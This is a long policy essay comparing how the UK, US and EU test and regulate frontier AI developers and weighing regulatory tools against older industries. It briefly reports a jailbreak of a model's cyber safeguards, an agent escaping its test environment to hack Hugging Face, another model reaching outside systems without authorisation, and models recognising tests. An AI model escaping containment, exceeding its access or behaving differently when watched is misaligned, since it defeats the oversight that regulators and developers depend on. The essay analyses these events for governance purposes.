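Even without agreed limits, several governments already test AI models, and some can compel developers to answer questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, has strong testers but no legal powers. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It has broad powers but only a few dozen staff. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, and CAISI had little say in the decision.

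### Staff, money and computing power

The table compares the three bodies, using figures from the AI Security Institute itself, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

| Body | Staff | Funding | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | £66 million a year | None; it tests models by agreement |
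| CAISI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's | About $15 million in 2026 | None; it tests models by agreement |
| AI Office (EU) | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance | From the Commission's budget | It can demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can restrict models and impose fines |

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The higher figure in the table includes half of a two-year loan. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) lists a $28 million request for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the congressman whose bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

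OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported that their stock awards averaged about $1.5 million each. Sixty such awards would roughly equal AISI's annual budget. AISI has advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in private companies. Some have taken government jobs anyway. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also came from industry.

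Companies can also move staff faster than governments can. In the month before it released its Fable 5 model, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards against cyberattacks by transferring staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The gap in computing power is probably the widest. AISI has priority access to British public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. One of the largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 specialised chips, which AISI shares with other researchers. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so this gap limits AISI's research more than its tests. Anthropic has promised American testers computing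 power and help from its staff, which would make the tests easier to run but would also make the government dependent on the company it was testing.

### Where governments keep up

AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the British technology department, DSIT. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the time it announced its latest agreements with developers, according to NIST, its parent agency. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AISI exercise in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they attacked its safeguards with their own algorithm.

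Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and its sister model Mythos list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. They list none from CAISI, but this is weak evidence about its skill, because it may have reported problems privately. In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd's office asked the White House about reports of that decision in its *CAISI Letter* (2026).

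Governments have an advantage in national-security testing because their intelligence agencies know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they cannot share widely. A tester can recognise that an answer would help someone build a weapon without knowing how the developer trained the model. AISI's interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In the EU, most of the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office.

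The American testers' position is less secure. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The steamboat inspectors also lost some of their best people to politics, in 1853, but they had statutory authority, whereas no law requires the companies or the rest of the government to listen to CAISI.

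### What officials can demand

The EU has the broadest written powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to require documents from any developer of general-purpose models that sells in the EU. If the documents are not enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to source code, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission enforces these rules centrally, so developers cannot choose a national regulator by moving their headquarters, the way platforms could under the GDPR.

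California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May.

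New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

At the federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government can review a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order focuses on cyberattacks and other national-security risks and states that it creates no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to stop a company that had already released its models.

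### Three days to stop, eighteen to restart

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

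On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off everyone.

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department most likely relied on export-control law, which lets it require a licence by letter and without public consultation. It is unclear whether a foreigner's use of a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review found that no single body of law squarely supported the order. Anthropic obeyed anyway, and the models were offline long before any court could have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

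The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow technique that exposed minor vulnerabilities. The company ran the same exploit task on eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight produced the same demonstration. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the security expert Alex Stamos also argued that many public models could do what the bypass allowed.

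These tests matter because of a simple comparison:

benefit of withdrawal = risk with the model available − risk with only the alternatives available

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the two risks are nearly equal and withdrawing the model achieves little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could check it because they had access to the eight models. The government may also have feared that someone would find a wider bypass, which would have made the first risk much larger. The Amazon report alone could not show whether such a bypass would be found.

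CAISI, the part of the government best placed to judge, seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer reports that the decision came out of a contest for influence among presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders. The experts played a larger role afterwards. Anthropic worked with officials and Amazon on a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and CAISI tested it. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable less useful for defending computer systems. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

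Officials stopped the models three days after their release, but took another eighteen days to agree on what would make them safe enough to restore. Politics took up some of that time. Even so, the episode shows that a state can stop a company while knowing little. The FAA could cap Boeing's production without understanding MCAS, but it tied the cap to quality problems its inspectors could see on the factory floor. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had no published standard for when a bypass was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, or for what Anthropic had to do to restore it.

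Anthropic said that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and it is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but the companies would be shaping the test for when the government should stop them.

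The order also had limited reach. The next day, according to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. Z.ai had presumably planned the release before the order, but the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn the model by sending a letter. The government also had its own reasons to settle, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry, which the government wants to lead the world.

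### A voluntary system that companies obey

On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, though it might have agreed without the threat. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI got approval for a broad release on 8 July and argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only.

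The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that in October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether developers could continue to share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because AISI depends on early access to American models.

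Secrecy also makes it hard to tell technical judgment from favouritism. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not prove the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether officials treated Anthropic like its competitors.

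### Europe's first enforcement case

The EU has a detailed law but has been slow to enforce it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers took effect within days of the Hugging Face attack.

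In October the EU AI Office revealed that it had formally requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

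The AI Office may not have jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this covers both incidents. But the Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training, so evidently not every duty depends on a product launch. If the exemption applies, the EU could fine a company for a risky product but not for an accident while testing it.

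The Commission is also under political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act this summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring the same response. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

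### What earlier regulators did not face

Frontier AI developers do not fully understand their own products. A Boeing engineer could trace how a faulty sensor would trigger MCAS, because people had designed each step. An AI model's abilities develop during training rather than being written line by line, and the company discovers many of them by testing, so it may not know about every risk a regulator asks about. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. For this reason, and because it cannot exactly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless.

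Developers also use powerful models before they sell them. Unlike an uncertified 737, which carries no passengers, an unreleased model can already write the company's software and, as happened in July, reach other people's computers. Pre-market approval would come too late to prevent such an accident. California's reports on internal use are a start, but they give the state only the company's own assessment, and the state's definition of a critical incident emphasizes death and injury, so a hack that hurts nobody may not count.

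Models can also sometimes recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test transcripts and records of ordinary use. The best model could pick out the test from a random pair about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people, and developers have released much more capable models since. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, and investigators eventually found it. A model may learn to recognise tests, and behave better in them, without anyone at the company intending it, in which case investigators would have no cheating program to find and possibly no employee who could report the behaviour.

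Finally, developers use AI to write code and run experiments, so each model can help build the next. The European Commission took thirteen months to fine Apple under the Digital Markets Act, which was fast by its standards. A developer that releases a new model every three months would release four during a case of that length.

### Can regulators use AI to catch up?

AI can help regulators most where they have too few people for repetitive work. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 attempts. The chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent attempts is:

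chance = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

Testers who make 200 attempts a day would have about a 6 percent chance of finding the problem in a 30-day review. If they used AI to write and score 20,000 attempts a day, the chance would be more than 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and an automated scorer will miss some dangerous answers, but a small team could still search far more thoroughly with AI than by hand. AI could also help the AI Office's 34 compliance staff read the documents they can now demand.

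AI tools canngive regulators documents that a company has not produced, settle whether the AI Act covers a test, or make a minister listen to CAISI. Companies can automate their work too, and they have more computing power and get each model first. Unless a regulator has early access, it has to examine the newest models using older ones, which it usually buys from the same few companies.

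## Which regulatory tools carry over to frontier AI?

However much AI helps regulators, they also need powers over its developers, and they can copy several from older industries. A power that worked for railways or aircraft will carry over to frontier AI only if the conditions that made it work there also hold for AI. To compare these powers, suppose a regulator's 20 specialists have 30 days to decide whether a developer may release a new model.

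Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so the team's 20 specialists can do 420 days of work. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists five risks for developers to address: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Split evenly, the team has four specialists and 84 days of work for each risk, if no other model is waiting. If five developers each release a model every three months, the regulator has an average of 1.6 reviews open at once, and only about 12 specialists for each.

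### Learning what the developer knows

Compelled disclosure would be the first tool to help the regulator's specialists, because they could immediately demand the developer's test results, its accident records and the messages in which its staff argued about both. With a tiny staff, the Bureau of Corporations used this power to expose Standard Oil's secret freight rates. But disclosure may not reveal everything a model can do, because the developer may not know, whereas the railways knew what they charged.

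Vague terms also let a developer decide that it has nothing to report. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, cites a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents it covers.

Regulators can reduce this problem by asking for numbers, as they did when they made railways keep uniform accounts. ARI wants developers to report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing research on their own, and how much of those systems' output a person checks. Developers would also have to report any major change within four business days. ARI would penalise false figures but never a truthful disclosure alone. A developer that expects punishment for finding a danger has a reason not to look for one. Khan would also have developers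 file unredacted safety reports with a regulator, since they could otherwise black out almost anything as a trade secret.

Dedicated supervision would help the specialists judge which documents to ask for. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law banning certain activities, such as training a model above a size threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would begin by reading reports, observing meetings and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills thinks this suits AI because the technology is changing too quickly for detailed rules and many of the worst risks are still speculative.

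A stronger version of this idea would assign a dedicated team to each company to work continuously. The team could also watch how the developer uses new models internally, which a pre-launch review would miss. Such teams are expensive, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

ARI illustrates the idea with a fictional company called Unicorn AI, where 10 to 12 examiners work permanently alongside the staff. When an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes only two, they notice and ask why. A separate group of government specialists tests the models. In the example of the 20 specialists, a permanent team could save them much of the first week by telling them which of the developer's tests to trust. But at 11 examiners per company, supervising five companies would take 55 people, nearly three times the regulator's whole staff. AI agents may reduce that number, as *The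 New AI Jobs in Supervision* predicts they will for bank examinations.

Wills admits that supervisors could make arbitrary decisions, take on too many problems, become a target for hackers or defer too much to companies that pay far better. Regulators could reduce the danger from hackers by inspecting a model's internal workings at the developer's offices, so that no copy leaves the building. They could also borrow some protections from banking, such as moving examiners between companies and studying the same issue at several companies at once.

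These measures would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had found most of its problems but acted too slowly. To prevent such delays, ARI would require each developer to state in advance which test results would make it stop. In the Unicorn story, government testers get further with cyberattacks than the company's testers did, and their results cross one of the company's published thresholds. The examiners send a letter, Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan, and it holds the model back because its own rules require it to. A real developer would probably argue for longer. It would also have a reason to set its thresholds high, so ARI wants the government to set minimum standards for them.

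### What happens on day 30?

Pre-market approval kept thalidomide off the American market because the manufacturer had to prove the drug was safe and lost money while it waited. A frontier developer would also lose money by waiting, perhaps more quickly, since its rivals release new models every few months. But the drug regulator had some idea of what counted as good evidence. The 20 specialists could reject an application with missing results, but they would struggle to decide which results were good enough for a risk such as loss of control.

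The main proposals disagree about what the government could do with its findings. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would eventually make the most capable models undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Simple arithmetic supports this:

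share of dangerous models stopped = chance of finishing on time × chance of finding the danger × chance that the finding stops the release

Suppose the specialists finish 60 percent of their reviews of dangerous models on time and find the danger in 80 percent of the reviews they finish. If they can block a release, they stop 48 percent of dangerous models. If they can only advise, and developers take their advice half the time, they stop 24 percent. If they can block a release and extend the deadline until they finish, they stop 80 percent.

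Congress abolished a similar deadline for new drugs in 1962. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic release. In ARI's scenario, testers can get more time if they give a reason in writing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends mandatory vetting with the power to refuse a release. Khan reports that Anthropic has proposed a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

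OpenAI's version does prevent one official from holding up a model indefinitely, perhaps for political reasons, which is a reasonable concern after the government's order against Anthropic in June 2026. A right to go to court would address that concern more safely than automatic release. ARI proposes something like this for emergencies. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

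ARI would also have the government evaluate a model before the developer uses it internally, with 45 days' notice in its scenario. That would require more reviews.

Independent testing exposed Volkswagen because the law set a limit on emissions and anyone could rent one of the cars. Few such limits exist for AI, and outsiders cannot buy access to an unreleased model. In ARI's scenario, the developer must give government testers a version of the model without safeguards. They examine it in their own secure environment, using tests the company has never seen. This would stop the developer from preparing for the tests, though the model might still detect that it was being tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside auditors with access to confidential information, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking designed to withstand deception.

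Suppose the specialists use AI to make 20,000 attempts a day to get dangerous help from the model, and in 20 days none succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a standard rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 / number of attempts = 3 / 400,000, or about 1 in 133,000

If users make 100 million similar requests, the model could still give about 750 dangerous answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each answer would help an attacker, which the test does not measure. The test also covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of. The specialists could reasonably refuse a release after finding one serious failure, but finding none would not prove that the model was safe.

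### Letting private companies do the checking

The 20 specialists cannot repeat all the developer's tests, so they will have to delegate some oversight to the developer. Delegation worked reasonably well in aircraft factories, where defects showed up quickly and inspectors could compare results. A regulator could similarly let a developer test how often its model refuses common harmful requests, and repeat a random sample of those tests. The regulator would have little to compare for rare disasters, as with Boeing's flight-control software, so government specialists should assess those risks themselves.

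In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a new industry of private regulators. Governments would set the results they want and license these regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed. To prevent AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, for example, a government panel would license only testing companies whose methods justified "high confidence" that the models could resist expert attacks.

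Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract investors and engineers who would never work for a government, and so to produce better testing tools. They concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. Even with five developers, a private regulator might have two clients and get half its income from each. Polluting factories in Gujarat had similar power over their auditors, who reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them.

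ARI would borrow parts of that remedy. Developers' fees would go through a government fund, and the law would limit how much of its income an auditor could get from any one developer. If there were five developers paying equal fees, that limit could not be below 20 percent, because even an auditor that worked for all five would get a fifth of its income from each. ARI would also have the government do all the examinations at first and bring in private auditors only once enough qualified ones existed. In the final stage, each developer would choose one auditor for each risk and the government would assign another.

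Khan questions whether private auditors are necessary. Governments usually use them when there are too many companies for government staff to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government examiners could start sooner, would not depend on the developers for income and could use classified information. Private auditors would make more sense if the number of developers or models grew substantially.

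*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes voluntary private regulation. Developers that passed a yearly audit by a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not have to compensate victims of fraud committed over it. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models.

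Developers might all choose the most lenient auditor. To discourage this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent auditor's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every company it had certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid careless auditors. But if one auditor certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every major developer to lawsuits, so officials might not dare to do it. The legal protection would also deny victims of misuse a route to compensation. Ball suggests that legislators could limit it to smaller harms, such as damage below $500 million. ARI would give developers no immunity for passing an examination.

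### Limits, expiry dates, fines and break-ups

On day 30 the specialists may have found nothing alarming but still have doubts. A limit on scale would let them approve the model for a few hundred organisations while they continued testing, much as the FAA capped Boeing's production. Officials can count a model's customers or measure the computing power a developer uses, just as they counted aircraft. Limiting customers is a less reliable safeguard for AI, because a single customer could do enormous damage with a dangerous model, and a developer can misuse or lose control of a model that has no customers. The limit would still reduce the number of potential attackers and give software companies time to fix the weaknesses the model can find.

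Permits that expire would make frontier AI developers return to the regulator. Volkswagen confessed when it could not get certificates for its next diesels, and the East India Company lost its monopolies when its charter came up for renewal. The authorities would not have had this leverage if the companies could have carried on without new permission. Frontier developers do not need such a permit now, but legislators could require one.

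A one-year permit for each model would achieve little if customers moved to a newer model after three months. The permit should therefore cover the developer's right to release any model. It could still become a formality, like the renewal of the East India Company's charter in 1793, if nobody prepared for the expiry date.

ARI's whole regulatory system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Lawmakers would have to check whether it worked, but the supporters of regulation would have to win the vote, whereas the East India Company had to seek renewal of its own charter. If Congress did nothing, the developers would be free of the rules.

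Fines work when a breach is clear and the company expects to get caught. Failing to hand over a document meets both conditions, and the specialists could fine a developer for every day of delay, as the European Commission did with Microsoft. Fines are much weaker at influencing whether a developer releases a risky model. A release that earns $10 million a day would cover California's maximum penalty of $1 million in less than two and a half hours. A much larger fine might change the decision, but the developer might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, and it may not know about the danger.

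A break-up would give the specialists nothing within 30 days. In other industries, the great long-term advantage of break-ups was that competition could replace supervision. Competition can lower prices, but it also gives AI developers a reason to release models sooner. Splitting one developer in two could leave the regulator supervising two companies that race each other with copies of the same technology. Each would have less money and computing power, which might slow the race instead, but investors could soon make up the difference. Break-ups may still be useful against monopoly or excessive political influence.

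| Tool | Why it worked before | Does that hold for frontier AI? | What it offers the 20 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | The company knew the answer, and officials could check its records | Partly: developers do not know all their models' abilities | The developer's test results and accident records |
| Dedicated supervision | There were few companies, and supervisors knew them well | There are few companies, but supervisors may still hesitate | Months of prior knowledge, if a separate team exists |
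| Pre-release approval | Delay cost the company money, and officials could recognise weak evidence | Delay is costly, but standards of evidence are poor | The power to refuse an incomplete application |
| Independent testing | There was a legal limit, and outsiders could get the product | Rarely, without new laws | Evidence of dangers, but no proof of safety |
| Delegated oversight | Officials could compare results quickly | For common failures only | More time for the hardest tests |
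| Limits on scale or pace | Officials could count the output | Yes for customers and computing power, no for copies of a downloaded model | A small release while testing continues |
| Time-limited permission | The company needed a renewal | Only if legislators create a permit | A second chance to refuse |
| Fines | The breach was clear and detection likely | For missing documents, but not for rare disasters | Daily penalties for delay |
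| Break-up | Competition replaced supervision | No: competition may increase the danger | Nothing within 30 days |

### Regulating the developer or the model

All of these tools need a rule about whom they cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, for example more than $1 billion a year, instead of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in California's vetoed bill, S.B. 1047.

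The calculations used to train a model are also hard to count. Regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies. A drug does not usually become riskier after it is made, but one bad decision by a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. AI developers likewise keep changing their models after release, while attackers look for new ways around the safeguards. Rules for the whole company could also cover its protection against spies and disloyal employees, which no test of a model would reveal. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026)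 also recommended targeting developers, although ARI's later blueprint combines a computing threshold with a minimum of $100 million a year in training costs.

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. Their answer to the spread of dangerous abilities to cheap models is weaker. They say frontier developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

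### Where the comparisons are weakest

Banking and nuclear power have accepted measures of risk. A nuclear regulator can ask how often a reactor's core is likely to suffer damage, and a bank supervisor can compare capital with risky assets. AI has no equivalent, so a decision to refuse a model could look arbitrary, and a court might overturn it. But regulators have started without good measures before. The first steamboat inspectors had no definition of a safe boiler, though later inspectors had a simple pressure test. Accepted measures can also mislead. German banks, for example, underestimated the risk of their own loans. The lack of measures for AI is a reason to give officials some discretion now and to fund research that would let them rely less on discretion.

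Whoever designs the new measures will strongly influence what the law requires. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI design them with AI developers, partly from data the developers supply. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decisions itself. Khan also warns Congress not to cancel state AI laws before the federal tests exist, because the public would have the protection of neither for a time.

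A developer might also move to a more lenient country, much as Citibank chose South Dakota. Legislators can counter this by regulating every developer that sells in their market, as the EU does. This gives a government with a large market leverage, but it does not help with models that people can download and run themselves. Khan notes that a developer cannot observe accidents involving such a model, let alone recall it. If a free model will have the same abilities in six months, withholding a commercial one provides at most six months of protection.

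Early rules may also favour large companies. Suppose an evaluation system costs each developer $20 million a year. That is 20 percent of the AI budget of a company spending $100 million, but 0.2 percent for one spending $10 billion. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they join the frontier. Paying examiners from general taxation would reduce the problem. Raising the threshold to $1 billion would too, but it would also exempt more companies that might build something dangerous.

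### The case for regulating less

Heavy regulation can cause harm well before it prevents any. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. Ball also worries that American developers could fall behind China at a time when "every month matters", and that a single regulator's rules tend to become more complicated and expensive over time.

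These are good reasons to avoid regulating every use of AI, but they apply less strongly to examining a few companies that spend billions. If a 30-day review delayed each release by the full 30 days, four releases a year would delay a developer by four months in total. But a permanent team could do much of the work while the developer was still finishing the model. Ball also supports some oversight of frontier developers, since the private scheme would audit them every year.

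In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience includes repairing software before attackers can exploit it and preparing hospitals for a biological attack. Unlike the nine tools, it protects people even from a model that no regulator can recall.

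However, hospitals and power companies may adapt slowly, while a small group of attackers can start using a new model the day it comes out. Defenders need warning of what the next model can do and time to prepare, which disclosure and limited releases can provide. The two approaches are compatible. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports transparency from developers, independent audits and a government able to track AI's progress.

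Governments could also build capacity before imposing strict rules. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends avoiding overregulation for now while quickly creating the institutions, information channels and legal powers that officials may need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly argued for starting with transparency laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expects extremely powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time to collect evidence, debate a second law and hire people to enforce it. Legislators could save some of that time by passing a single law under which disclosure and hiring begin immediately and the power to block a release takes effect on a fixed later date. Congress could start from a bill called FRONTIER, described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, which would combine transparency requirements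 and audits with an emergency power.
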